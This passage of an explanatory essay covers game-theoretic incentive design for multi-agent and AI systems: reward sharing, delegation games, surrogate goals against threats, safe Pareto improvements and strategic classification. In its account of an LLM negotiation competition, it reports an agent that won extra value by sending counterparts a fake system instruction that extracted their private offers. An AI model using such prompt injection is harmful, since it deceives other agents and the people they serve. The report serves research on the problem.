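The agent's actions can't change the second term, so both rewards rank those actions in the same order and lead to the same equilibria. But the agent can learn more easily from its marginal contribution. Suppose 100 agents are trying out actions, and each adds 1 to W or subtracts 1 from it at random. The other 99 agents typically move W by about 10, which hides an agent's own effect of 1 if it sees only the shared reward. Its marginal contribution shows that effect directly. However, to calculate this contribution, the designer has to work out what would have happened without the agent, which may require a simulation.

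A shared reward and marginal contributions both create a *potential game*. In such a game, one function, called the potential, changes by exactly as much as an agent's payoff whenever that agent alone changes its action. Here the potential is W. If agents with a finite number of actions keep improving their payoffs one at a time, W rises until they reach an equilibrium. The best outcome is always an equilibrium, but the agents may stop at a worse one, where no agent can raise W by changing only its own action.

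The selfish programs in the server example also play a potential game, but with a different potential. It is the sum, over all servers, of the time with one user, the time with two users, and so on up to the current number. The potential falls whenever a program shortens its own running time. On the way to the best arrangement, the potential falls from 16 to 14.5 and then to 14, while the total running time rises from 16 to 16.5 and then falls to 15. The programs reach the best arrangement because they are minimising something other than the total. A designer might therefore do better by rewarding agents for something other than W.

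In *Distributed Welfare Games* (2013), Jason Marden and Adam Wierman study rewards of this kind. The designer chooses a rule that divides the value produced at each resource among the agents there.

A small covering problem shows how such a rule can help. Two drones each watch one site, and a site's value counts only once if both watch it. Drone 1 can watch site X, worth 10, or site Y, worth 9. Drone 2 can watch X or site Z, worth 1. The table gives the total value for each pair of choices.

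| | Drone 2 watches X | Drone 2 watches Z |
|---|---|---|
| Drone 1 watches X | 10 | 11 |
| Drone 1 watches Y | 19 | 10 |

Suppose drone 1 starts at X, drone 2 starts at Z, and each receives its marginal contribution. Drone 1 gets 10 and would get only 9 at Y. Drone 2 gets 1 and would get nothing at X, because drone 1 is already there. Both therefore stay, and the total remains 11, although it would be 19 with drone 1 at Y and drone 2 at X.

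If Y were worth almost 10 and Z almost nothing, the drones could end up with barely more than half of the best total. A theorem by Adrian Vetta about games in which extra coverage brings diminishing returns guarantees them at least half. Chen and colleagues prove that this guarantee remains exactly 1/2 however altruistic the agents are.

Martin Gairing (2009), in *Covering Games*, found a rule with a better guarantee. An agent that watches a site alone receives its full value. If k agents watch it, each receives a share sₖ of the value, where s₁ = 1 and

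sₖ₊₁ = k × sₖ − 1/(e − 1),

with e ≈ 2.718. Two agents therefore receive about 0.418 of the value each, and three receive about 0.254 each.

Drone 2 would now get 4.18 at X, so it leaves Z for X, and the total falls from 11 to 10. But this move cuts drone 1's reward at X to 4.18, so drone 1 moves to Y for 9, and the total rises to 19. The rule rewards drone 2 for duplicating drone 1's work, which gives drone 1 a reason to go elsewhere. In every covering problem, an equilibrium under Gairing's rule achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best total.

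Gairing's rule can also do worse than marginal contributions. If Y and Z were both worth 4, each drone would get 4.18 for sharing X but only 4 for watching another site alone, so both would watch X, for a total of 10. Drones rewarded for marginal contributions would separate and reach 14. A designer who expects the agents to find a good equilibrium may therefore prefer marginal contributions, even though Gairing's rule offers more protection against a bad one.

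The rewards under these rules don't always add up to the value produced. When both drones watch X, which is worth 10, the rewards total 20 under a shared reward, 0 under marginal contributions, and 8.36 under Gairing's rule.

Such rules would be hard to use for paying people. In *Moral Hazard in Teams*, Bengt Holmström (1982) showed that when partners choose their effort privately and divide all their earnings among themselves, there is generally no way of dividing the money that makes the efficient effort an equilibrium. In the earlier example of a shared project, each unit of effort earned 2 in total, but a selfish partner received only half of that and so put in 1/2 instead of the efficient 1. Motivating both partners fully would require paying each of them the whole earnings.

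A software agent's reward can be a number used only in training or planning, so a designer can credit every agent with the whole total at no expense. But doing so costs money if the agents belong to different owners who want to be paid for their contributions.

### When each agent serves a different person

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) studies agents that each act for a different person, the agent's *principal*. It measures four aspects of the situation, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

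| Measure | What a score of 1 means |
|---|---|
| Individual alignment | The agent has the same preferences as its principal |
| Individual capability | The agent chooses a best response to the others |
| Collective alignment | All the agents have the same preferences |
| Collective capability | The agents achieve the best total available to them |

Sourbut and colleagues measure individual alignment by converting the agent's and the principal's payoffs to a common scale and calculating how far apart they are. A score of 0 means their preferences are exactly opposed. Individual capability is how close the agent comes to its best response, on a scale that starts at its worst one. Any combination of the four scores is possible, so highly capable agents may serve their principals faithfully and still cooperate badly with one another.

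In their example, two self-driving cars choose between a motorway worth 6 and a beach road worth 2. Congestion lowers the value for each car by 3 if both choose the motorway, and by 2 if both choose the beach road. The motorway is better for each car whatever the other does, so both take it and each gets 3. If one took the beach road instead, the average would be 4. Cars that coordinated to reach an average of 4 would score 1 for collective capability, while an average of 3.5 would score 1/2. Coordination cannot give both cars 6, because only one can have the motorway to itself. The remaining gap between 4 and 6 reflects their conflicting interests.

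Sourbut and colleagues prove an upper limit on how far the principals can fall short of their best possible total. The limit depends on how badly the agents misrepresent their principals and how much they lose through their own mistakes and through failing to cooperate. In some games, small mistakes compound and destroy nearly all the value.

Perfectly loyal, capable and cooperative agents can still miss the best total for their principals, because they may measure their principals' gains in different units. They will reach an outcome that nobody can improve on without making some principal worse off, but another outcome may have a higher total. Suppose two agents choose between two plans. The first is worth 10 to Ana and nothing to Ben, and the second is worth nothing to Ana and 6 to Ben. Ana's agent uses a scale on which her best plan scores 1, while Ben's agent records his gain as 6. Each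 agent ranks the plans as its principal does, so both are fully loyal. But they choose the second plan because it totals 6 on their scales and the first totals only 1, even though the first is worth more in total to Ana and Ben.

The prisoner's dilemma has the same difficulty, since adding b times someone else's payoff to one's own makes sense only if the two payoffs are in comparable units. The designer of a drone team can impose one unit on all the drones, but people with separate agents would first have to agree on one.

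Sourbut and colleagues generated random games and varied one measure at a time, holding the other three at 0.9. For each setting they used 25 games of about ten outcomes. The principals' average welfare rose with each of the four measures. Alignment mattered more than capability, which they attribute to coordination being easy in small games. The general pattern held in games with up to 1,000 outcomes.

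These experiments check the mathematics more than they test how AI systems behave. The researchers set the level of collective capability, then selected outcomes that matched it, so some positive relationship was built in. The model also leaves out how principals respond to one another's choice of agent, so it does not capture a principal's temptation to switch to a selfish agent.

Measuring real agents would be harder. Sourbut and colleagues found that alignment is much easier than capability to estimate from a sample of outcomes, because an observer may never see the better outcomes that the agents failed to reach. To separate individual from collective capability, the observer also has to see the agents act both alone and together.

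### What happens when language models are warm or ruthless

*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) lists as an open question whether delegating decisions to AI agents makes cooperation more or less likely. It cites experiments in which a few bots acting at random helped people coordinate in a network, and in which players who always cooperated kept cooperation going among more self-interested people. In mathematical models, a small fraction of unconditional cooperators can also sustain cooperation, but the benefit depends on how the rest of the population adapts.

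The largest experiment here on the social behaviour of language-model agents is a negotiation competition. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, recruited 253 people from more than 50 countries to write instructions for negotiating agents that all ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Every agent negotiated with every other. Some negotiations concerned only a price, as in the sale of a chair. In others, such as a job offer or a lease, both sides could gain by trading concessions on different issues. The 2025 version of the paper reports about 120,000 negotiations, and the published version reports more than 180,000, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026).

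Vaccaro and colleagues used another language model, GPT-4.5, to score how much each set of instructions emphasised warmth and dominance, and one of the researchers checked some of the scores. Warm agents reached deals more often. In negotiations over several issues, they also earned more points for themselves and created more value for the two sides together. But when they reached a deal, they got less from it than colder agents did. Dominant agents got more from the deals they reached and created less joint value.

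In an invented example, a warm agent closes 80% of its negotiations and earns 45 points per deal, while a cold agent closes 60% and earns 55. The warm agent averages 36 points per negotiation, and the cold agent averages 33. Unlike the selfish agent in the prisoner's dilemma, the other side responds to how the agent treats it, because it can walk away. The competition's instructions reminded every agent that it could do so.

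One participant told an agent called The Art of the Deal to use "ruthless tactics" and to care only about winning. MIT Sloan reports that other agents routinely walked away from it, so it struggled to claim value. Another participant told an agent called Therapist 2.0 to build rapport above all else, but also to use what it learned to get "every drop of value" out of the deal. Therapist 2.0 did well for both itself and its counterparts.

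Therapist 2.0 had a warm manner and a largely selfish goal. The warmth scores reflect how friendly and empathetic the instructions were, which may have little to do with how much weight an agent gives to the other side's payoff. The competition is therefore better evidence for the benefits of a considerate manner than for those of a considerate goal. The researchers also did not assign warmth at random, so people who wrote warm instructions may have written better ones in other ways too. GPT-4o-mini was a small model even in 2025, and stronger models may respond differently to warmth.

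The agents met only once, so a counterpart could not punish bad treatment in a later negotiation. This helped an agent called Inject+Voss, which sent its counterparts a message disguised as a system instruction. The message told them to list their offers, from opening to best and final, and said the answers would stay hidden. Many agents complied, and Inject+Voss claimed more value than any other agent in the 2025 analysis. Its counterparts' ratings of the experience were among the lowest 4% in the competition, which hurt its overall ranking because the organisers also scored agents on the impression they left.

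The overall winner, NegoMate, prepared for each negotiation by working out its priorities, its walk-away point and what the other side probably wanted. It reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations and ranked near the top for joint value, its own gains and its counterparts' satisfaction. Its instructions also included safeguards to stop other agents from extracting its plans.

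## Can an agent's goals be chosen so that threats do less harm?

Walking away protects a negotiating agent from a bad offer but not from a threat. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*. Alice tells Bob's AI agent that unless Bob leaves the local market, she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business. The threat can work only because the agent wants to protect the business. An agent without that goal would ignore Alice, but it would be useless to Bob. Others can therefore pressure an agent's designer by threatening to cause whatever the agent visibly tries to prevent.

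### Giving in, refusing and changing the target

Suppose, with invented figures, that leaving the market costs Bob 40 and brings Alice 40, while the advertisements cost Alice 10 and Bob 100. Bob's agent gives in to 70% of such threats. It refuses the rest, because it sometimes mistakes a serious threat for a bluff, and Alice then always runs the advertisements. On average, a threat costs Bob

0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 100 = 58

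and brings Alice 0.7 × 40 − 0.3 × 10 = 25. More than half of Bob's loss comes from the advertisements, which bring Alice nothing.

If the agent always gave in, Bob would lose only 40 per threat. But Alice would gain 40 instead of 25, which would encourage her and others to make more threats. With 50% more threats, Bob would be worse off than before.

The agent could instead refuse every threat. If Alice believes this, she has no reason to threaten, and Bob loses nothing. If she makes a threat and carries it out anyway, because she doubts the policy or wants to punish it, Bob loses 100.

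A *surrogate goal* is a goal added to an agent so that threats target that goal instead of what the designer cares about. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research group in London, says in *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* that Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in 2016 while working there. Tobias Baumann coined the term a year later in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*.

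Bob might give his agent the goal of preventing Alice from burning her own money. If the agent minds her burning 10 as much as it minds the advertisements, she can threaten to burn 10 instead. The agent still gives in 70% of the time, and Alice still earns 25 on average. But when the agent refuses, she burns her money and Bob loses nothing, so his average loss falls to 28.

| Agent's policy | Bob's average loss per threat | Alice's average gain per threat |
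|---|---|---|
| Gives in 70% of the time | 58 | 25 |
| Always gives in | 40 | 40 |
| Always refuses, and Alice threatens anyway | 100 | −10 |
| Surrogate goal, gives in 70% of the time | 28 | 25 |

With these figures, refusing is better than the surrogate goal if fewer than 28% of potential threateners would go ahead regardless. Baumann worries about those who would, because a policy of refusing makes threateners worse off and so gives them a reason to punish it. They would target what the designer really cares about, since only that could discourage the designer from adopting the policy. A surrogate goal leaves threateners as well off as before. Baumann accepts that this argument is not decisive and that refusing may still be useful. He suggests adopting the surrogate goal first, so that any punishment for a tougher policy falls on the surrogate.

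### Choosing the surrogate

Baumann's example is an agent that strongly wants to prevent the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Such spheres hardly ever arise by accident, so the goal would not distract the agent from its normal work. The agent could instead object to the spheres only when somebody makes them to carry out a threat, but it would then have to distinguish threats from ordinary offers to trade. Baumann also suggests making the agent's dislike grow with the size of the sphere. Otherwise, a threatener who wanted to raise the stakes might also threaten the original goal.

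In the example, Alice earns 25 whichever threat she makes, so she may still threaten the advertisements. Bob could have the agent give in slightly less often to threats against the business, say 69% of the time. Threatening the advertisements would then earn her 24.5, so she would prefer to threaten to burn money. But if she overlooks the surrogate goal, Bob's average loss would rise from 58 to 58.6.

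A larger difficulty is that threateners know better than the agent how much carrying out a threat would hurt them. Baumann discusses this problem in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* and models it in *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019), where only the threatener knows how much it would lose, through its reputation or the reactions of third parties, by carrying out each threat. Suppose some threateners can run the advertisements for 5. If the agent gives in to threats against the business 69% of the time, these threateners earn about 26 by threatening the business and 25 by threatening to burn 10. To redirect them to the surrogate, the agent would have to give in to threats against the business less than two-thirds of the time. Bob would then lose more if a threatener overlooked the surrogate.

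Making a surrogate goal work is even harder when several people care about the same thing. If Alice's relatives also want her to live, a threat to kill her pressures the whole family, while a threat to create her particular sphere pressures only her. Baumann proposes that people with similar goals adopt similar surrogates, but sees no obvious way for them to coordinate on which ones.

### Improving the outcome without predicting it

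Bob does not need to know how often his agent gives in. If it gives in to a fraction g of threats, the surrogate goal reduces his average loss from 40g + 100(1 − g) to 40g, while Alice's gain stays the same. This assumes that Alice switches to the new threat and that the agent responds to it as it would have responded to the old one.

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, generalise this idea. Let G be the original game, G′ the game created by new instructions, and Π(G) the outcome that the agents would reach in G. If uᵢ is designer i's true payoff, G′ is a *safe Pareto improvement* on G when

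uᵢ(Π(G′)) ≥ uᵢ(Π(G)) for every designer i, with certainty.

The new instructions leave every designer at least as well off no matter how the agents would have played the original game, so the designers do not have to estimate how likely each outcome is.

In the main example, the Demand Game, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want an oil-rich desert. Each country's parliament delegates the decision to a commission, which chooses whether to raise an army and whether to demand the desert. The table lists Aliceland's payoff first.

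| | B: army, demands | B: army, refrains | B: no army, demands | B: no army, refrains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: army, demands | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| A: army, refrains | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| A: no army, demands | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| A: no army, refrains | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Each country does better with an army whatever the other does, so both commissions raise one. That leaves the four cells at the top left of the table. In two equilibria, one country demands the desert and the other refrains. In a third, each demands it with probability 1/4. Even skilled commissions may expect different equilibria, so that both demand the desert and start a war in which each country loses 3.

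Now suppose both parliaments tell their commissions not to raise an army. The commissions are also told to treat a clash of demands as worth −3 to each country, although without armies it is actually worth 1.

| Payoffs that the commissions act on | B demands | B refrains |
|---|---|---|
| A demands | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| A refrains | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

The commissions face the same numbers as before, so they should make the same choices. When they would have gone to war, they now make conflicting demands without armies, and each country gets 1 instead of −3. The payoffs from other outcomes don't change. In the equilibrium with random choices, for example, war would have broken out one time in 16, so the new instructions raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1.

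The false payoff of −3 is essential. If the commissions acted on the true payoff of 1, demanding would be best whatever the other did, so both would demand and each country would get 1. A parliament that had expected the other side to back down, and so expected 2, would reject this arrangement.

### What the argument assumes about the agents

An action is strictly dominated if some other action is better no matter what the other agents do. The first of Oesterheld and Conitzer's two assumptions is that agents never choose such actions, and that removing them does not change how the agents play. The options without an army are strictly dominated in the original game, so the parliaments can ignore them.

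The second assumption is that agents play *isomorphic* games in the same way. Two games are isomorphic if renaming the actions and rescaling each player's payoffs (multiplying them by a positive number and adding a constant) turns one game into the other. It links war in the original game to the harmless clash in the new one.

Schelling's work on focal points, the solutions people settle on because they stand out, gives a reason to doubt the second assumption, since names and settings can influence which equilibrium people choose. Suppose both commissions would have refrained when armies were involved, but Aliceland's is bolder when it only has to send its leader. Bobbesia's payoff then falls from 1 to 0, so the new instructions were not safe. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that any context that matters should count as part of the game, in which case the assumption would not apply unless the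 context carried over too. The theorem then still holds, but designers have to judge whether their agents would treat the two situations alike.

The same reasoning can help someone who chooses which game others will play. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) compares three versions of the game of chicken. The first includes a strictly dominated action, and the second leaves it out. The third is the second with every payoff x replaced by 2x + 4. The first assumption implies that people play the first two versions alike, and the second assumption implies that they play the last two alike. Because 2x + 4 exceeds x for every payoff in the example, the third version is a safe improvement on the first, and the chooser can know this without predicting who will swerve.

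When two mechanisms each have several equilibria, a designer could use such comparisons to choose between them, instead of comparing only their worst equilibria, as the price of anarchy does. The designer could also look for safe improvements in something other than the players' welfare, such as profit. With arbitrary assumptions about how games correspond, finding safe improvements is co-NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. But Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that for most natural assumptions, simple steps like the one linking the three games are enough to find every safe improvement that follows from those assumptions, and they give an efficient algorithm for doing so.

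### Would designers adopt such goals?

A surrogate goal works only if the threatener believes in it. Once Alice has threatened to burn her money, Bob wants the agent to ignore her, because he loses nothing if she burns it. If she expects him to override the agent, she will threaten the business instead. Baumann adds that a designer who has installed a surrogate goal has a reason to hide it, because revealing it may attract threats. He therefore suggests announcing the goal before installing it, or building it into an AI system from the start. If Alice still does not believe in it, she threatens the business and the agent responds as it would have without the surrogate goal, so Bob is no worse off.

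Designers may also be tempted to make their agents more aggressive once conflict does them less harm. In the Demand Game, suppose Bobbesia's commission demands the desert a quarter of the time. Under the new instructions, Aliceland could raise its average payoff from 1 to 1.75 by having its commission always demand the desert. In the original game, the same policy would have earned 0.75, no more than the equilibrium with random choices. If both parliaments did this under the new instructions, each country would get 1, and a country that would otherwise have got 2 would regret the agreement.

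To prevent this, each parliament can make its instructions conditional on the other's. For example, if Aliceland changes its agreed instructions, Bobbesia's commission raises an army and demands the desert. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that such conditional instructions can form an equilibrium among programs that read each other, as long as each player expects at least as much from the original game as it could secure alone. But Bobbesia has to notice the change, and a parliament might evade the condition by quietly appointing a more aggressive commission.

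Bob faces the same temptation. If his agent gave in to only half of the threats to burn money, each would cost him 20 instead of 28. But Alice would then earn only 15 from each, so if she noticed, she would go back to threatening the advertisements, which would still earn her 25. So Bob benefits from a tougher response to the surrogate threat only if he can conceal it.

Oesterheld and Conitzer also explain why a designer who can make commitments would settle for a safe improvement instead of committing to whatever action is most profitable. They argue that people often resist commitments that plainly leave them worse off, out of a sense of fairness or to protect their reputation. People have less reason to resist a change that does not hurt them.

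The original argument applied to designers who could not say how likely each outcome was. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) asks whether designers who can assign these probabilities and who maximise their expected payoffs would also want safe improvements. In its example, two people let AI assistants schedule a meeting. Agreeing on slot 1 is worth 3 to the first person and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 and 3, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants disagree, both people get nothing. Each person may expect the other's assistant to give way, and so submit a program that insists on their own favourite slot.

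DiGiovanni and colleagues add a step they call renegotiation. Each program first works out what would happen if both followed their original plans. If that outcome is wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement, they adopt it. Otherwise they follow their original plans. Here, both could propose slot 3 whenever they would have disagreed. A designer who adds this step expects to do at least as well as without it, provided other programs don't punish programs for including it.

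The designers still have to agree on an improvement, and the first person would rather replace disagreement with slot 1. To reduce this problem, DiGiovanni and colleagues let each program announce a set of acceptable improvements, which can depend on the other program. If the two sets overlap, the programs choose an efficient outcome from the overlap.

With this method and some further assumptions about beliefs, DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that designers lose nothing by using programs that together guarantee each of them a minimum payoff. This minimum is the lowest payoff a designer gets in any efficient (Pareto-optimal) outcome, which is 1 for each person in the scheduling example. Accepting this fallback does not weaken a designer's bargaining position, because the fallback gives the other side only what it would get from its worst efficient deal. The other side has no reason to reject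 better deals in the hope of getting the fallback.

The guarantee covers only that minimum. Designers do at least as well by renegotiating but may not gain, so DiGiovanni and colleagues also assume that indifferent designers choose to renegotiate. Their proof takes as given what each designer believes about the other programs. With slot 3 as a fallback, insisting on a favourite slot becomes less risky, so designers who know about the fallback may insist more often.

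### How often safe improvements exist

Even willing designers need a game that has a safe improvement. The Demand Game has one because players can choose options without an army. Many games lack such extra options, but designers can create a safe improvement by agreeing to pay each other.

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) illustrates this with a game of chicken in which player 2 has an extra action, "concede".

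| Original payoffs | Player 2 dares | Player 2 swerves | Player 2 concedes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 dares | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
| Player 1 swerves | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

Player 2 always does better by swerving than by conceding, so nobody expects a concession. But the players can agree to each choose one of two tokens, "dare" or "swerve", and commit to acting on the result. If player 1 picks "dare" and player 2 picks "swerve", player 1 dares, player 2 concedes, and player 1 transfers 3 units to player 2. Player 1 ends up with 5 and player 2 with 3, instead of 5 and 1.

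Similar rules for the other results turn every payoff v in the original game of chicken into 0.5v + 2.5. A double "dare" now gives each player −2 instead of −9, and a double "swerve" gives each 4 instead of 3. No payoff falls, and the two games are isomorphic, so the agreement is a safe improvement.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld compared several kinds of agreement in randomly generated games. They found that their new methods, especially payments between players, made safe improvements substantially more common and larger than earlier methods did. They also proved that if players can sell an outsider a contract whose payout depends on the tokens, a safe improvement exists in almost any game that is not constant-sum. In a constant-sum game, the payoffs always add up to the same total, so one side can gain only at another's expense.

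These results show how widely the mathematics applies, but random games may not resemble real disputes. The method also requires commitments that everyone can rely on after seeing the tokens. In the example, player 2 must then concede, although swerving would give it a higher payoff.

### Surrogate goals in language models

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues tested whether language models can treat a surrogate threat like a real one. They used GPT-4 to draft 101 scenarios, then filtered and corrected them. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant unless the owner buys an advertisement in its directory. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn as much of its own money as the rumours would have cost it. The researchers compared four methods.

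| Method | How it works |
|---|---|
| Prompting | Instructions explain surrogate goals and tell the model to adopt one |
| Fine-tuning | Further training teaches the model to answer surrogate threats as it answered ordinary ones |
| Three-step scaffolding | Separate prompts detect a surrogate threat, translate it into an ordinary threat, and answer the translation |
| Scaffolding with fine-tuned translation | The same three steps, with a model specially trained for the second |

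For each scenario, the researchers sampled 20 answers from each model to estimate how often the unmodified model gave in to the ordinary threat and how often the modified model gave in to the surrogate threat. They squared the difference between the two rates and averaged the results over the scenarios. If the unmodified model gave in 14 times out of 20 and the modified model 10 times out of 20, the difference is 0.2 and its square is 0.04. Some of that could be due to chance, because two samples of 20 often differ even when the underlying rates are equal. The researchers therefore subtracted an estimate of the sampling error, which would leave about 0.016 in this example.

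Fine-tuning matched the ordinary responses best, three-step scaffolding did almost as well, and simple prompting did much worse. The ranking was the same across the language models tested, but the researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5. That model often refused to translate threats, so its scaffolding results covered only 55 of the 101 scenarios. Training GPT-3.5 on its own earlier answers worked better than training it on answers from the more capable GPT-4.

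A surrogate goal should not change what an agent does when nobody is making a threat. To check this, the researchers wrote 1,216 scenarios in which the model could stop money from being burned by something other than a threat, such as a bush fire. Scaffolding changed how often the models acted by at most 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model. Prompting changed it by slightly more than 5 points when the models reasoned before answering, and by more than 10 when they did not. Fine-tuning changed it by about 9 points.

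Prompting also had inconsistent effects on general ability. Claude 3 Opus scored much worse on standard tests, apparently because it refused more questions, while GPT-4's scores did not fall. Scaffolding and fine-tuning had little or no effect on these scores. The researchers also included pointless threats, such as a threat to spend $100 on pineapple pizzas, to check that models did not start giving in to everything. Scaffolding and fine-tuning did well on this check, while prompting's results varied between models.

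Scaffolding had the fewest side effects because it separates the decision from the surrogate goal. If the first step finds no surrogate threat, the model receives the original text with its usual instructions; otherwise, the model that decides receives only the translated threat. When detection and translation work perfectly, its responses to surrogate threats must therefore match its responses to ordinary threats. A model that did everything in one prompt could take into account that burning money does not hurt its user, and might therefore refuse more often.

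The experiment supports the assumption that an agent can play two equivalent games the same way, at least in short scenarios with two possible answers. But no threatener took part, so it does not show that real threats would shift to the surrogate. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones might follow a simple prompt better. The researchers also had to write long instructions to get varied responses, because some models would otherwise never give in, and many gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones.

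The translation would be harder in richer situations. A business owner might answer an attack with a positive advertising campaign, but the matching response to burnt money is unclear. Scaffolding also doesn't solve the problem of trust, because it is ordinary code outside the model, and Bob could remove it.

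## How do people and firms adapt to a system that scores or ranks them?

A credit score or a search ranking applies one rule to many people. No one person can influence the rule alone, so each takes it as given and looks for the easiest way to do well under it. The scoring rule is therefore a commitment, as in earlier sections. But the designer usually wants the score to measure something, and people's responses can make it less accurate. For example, *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) points out that hospitals may change how they care for patients to raise their performance figures, whether or not the patients become healthier.

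### When everyone can see the rule

Children whose parents own many books tend to do better at school. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the hypothetical example of a school that uses the number of books parents own to decide whom to admit. Parents who hear about this could buy books they never read, just to get their children in.

Their model has two players, a Jury and a Contestant. The Jury publishes a classifier, a rule that accepts or rejects people based on their features. The Contestant sees the rule and can change their features, but doing so lowers their payoff. The Contestant gets 1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection, so they will change their features to get in if that reduces the payoff by less than 2. The Jury wants to accept the people it would have accepted on their original features.

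Suppose the school wants children from homes that had more than 100 books before it announced the rule, and that each extra book costs a family 0.04. If the school asks for 100 books, every family with more than 50 will buy enough to reach 100, because doing so costs less than 2, the value of admission. The school can correct for this by asking for 150. Then only families that started with more than 100 books will find it worthwhile to reach the threshold.

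The school now admits exactly the children it wanted, but a family that already had 110 books has to spend 1.6 on 40 useless ones. The correction also assumes books are equally affordable for everyone. If a book costs a richer family only 0.02, that family can start with just over 50 books and buy enough to get in. A cutoff of 200 would stop this, but would also exclude poorer families with between 100 and 150 books.

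To choose the cutoff, the school has to know how much it costs people to change their features. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for costs like those in the book example, where each state has a price and people pay the difference. For arbitrary costs, they prove that even coming close to the best rule is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in every large case. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) adds that, under a standard assumption in computer science, no fast method always finds even a locally best rule, one that no small change would improve.

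The designer may not need to know the exact costs of gaming, however. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam data from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. A spammer can easily change some features of a message, but removing the link to a malicious website defeats the message's purpose. Their classifier outperformed a standard one even when they had estimated the costs badly and spammers gamed it only a little. The researchers simulated the spammers' responses, so the test does not show how real spammers would have reacted.

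### Gaming a score and improving what it measures

Hardt and colleagues treat every change people make as gaming, but a student who studies for an exam does what the teacher wanted. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) ask in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* which scoring rules lead people to improve what the score is supposed to measure.

The numbers in this classroom example are invented.

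| One hour of | Points added to exam | Points added to homework |
|---|---|---|
| Studying | 1 | 1 |
| Cheating on homework | 0 | 3 |

If the exam has weight e in the final grade and homework has weight h, an hour of studying adds e + h to the grade and an hour of cheating adds 3h. Students therefore study only if the exam counts at least twice as much as homework (e ≥ 2h).

Now suppose the teacher chooses the weights from old data, collected when the marks did not count towards anything and nobody cheated. If exams and homework were equally accurate measures of learning, the best prediction gives each a weight of 1/2. An hour of studying then adds 1 to the grade, and an hour of cheating adds 1.5. A student with ten hours can get 10 by studying or 15 by cheating. The weights predicted learning well in the old data, but using them for grades causes students to cheat and learn nothing.

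Sometimes no weights work. Kleinberg and Raghavan's general condition depends on how easily people can replace the wanted effort with something else. Let αₖᵢ be the amount that an hour of activity k adds to feature i, such as the exam mark. To test whether a rule can induce activity j, find

κ = the smallest total of y₁ + y₂ + …, such that Σₖ αₖᵢyₖ ≥ αⱼᵢ for every feature i.

Here yₖ is the number of hours, zero or more, spent on activity k, and κ is the least time in which someone could match or beat everything that an hour of the wanted activity adds. It is never above 1, because spending an hour on the wanted activity itself is always an option. If κ equals 1, some weighted sum of the features makes the wanted activity a best response, but if κ is below 1, no rule that rewards higher marks can do so, however complicated. In the table, only studying raises the exam mark, so κ is 1.

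Wanted effort can pass this test even if other kinds of effort raise each mark faster. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's example, an hour of studying adds 2 to both marks, an hour of cheating on the exam adds 3 to the exam mark, and an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework mark. Matching an hour of studying takes 80 minutes of cheating, 40 of each kind, so studying is the best use of time as long as the exam counts for between one third and two thirds of the grade. If an hour of studying added only 1 to each mark, students could match it with 20 minutes of each kind of cheating and use the remaining 20 minutes to raise their marks further, so no grading rule could make them study.

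The same test applies when the evaluator wants a mix of activities. If any rule that rewards higher marks can induce the mix, a weighted sum can too. A review site could apply this to restaurants, which can buy good reviews or pay people to check in. Better food raises both the rating and the number of visitors, so a ranking that uses both gives restaurants more reason to improve the food.

To use the condition, the evaluator needs to know how people can convert effort into features, and those people need to understand the rule. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the analysis to people who may know neither the full rule nor how the features affect one another. Some responses are neither gaming nor improvement. Kleinberg and Raghavan cite Virginia Eubanks's concern that families might avoid food aid they need because a child welfare tool counts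 their use of public services towards their risk score.

### Retraining can settle on a bad rule

Developers commonly deal with changes in behaviour by retraining the model on newer data. In the classroom, the retraining could go on forever. Once students cheat, homework no longer indicates who has learned, so a retrained rule relies on the exam. Students then study, homework becomes informative again, and the next retraining gives homework weight again.

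Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study when retraining settles down and what it settles on. They call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it predicts. Let R(θ, φ) be the average error of rule θ on the data that people produce when rule φ is in use. Retraining replaces the current rule φ with the θ that minimises R(θ, φ). A rule θ* is *performatively stable* if retraining leaves it unchanged:

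θ* minimises R(θ, θ*).

A rule is *performatively optimal* if it has the smallest error once people have responded to it:

θ minimises R(θ, θ).

A stable rule is the best one for the data it produces, but another rule might produce data on which it does better still.

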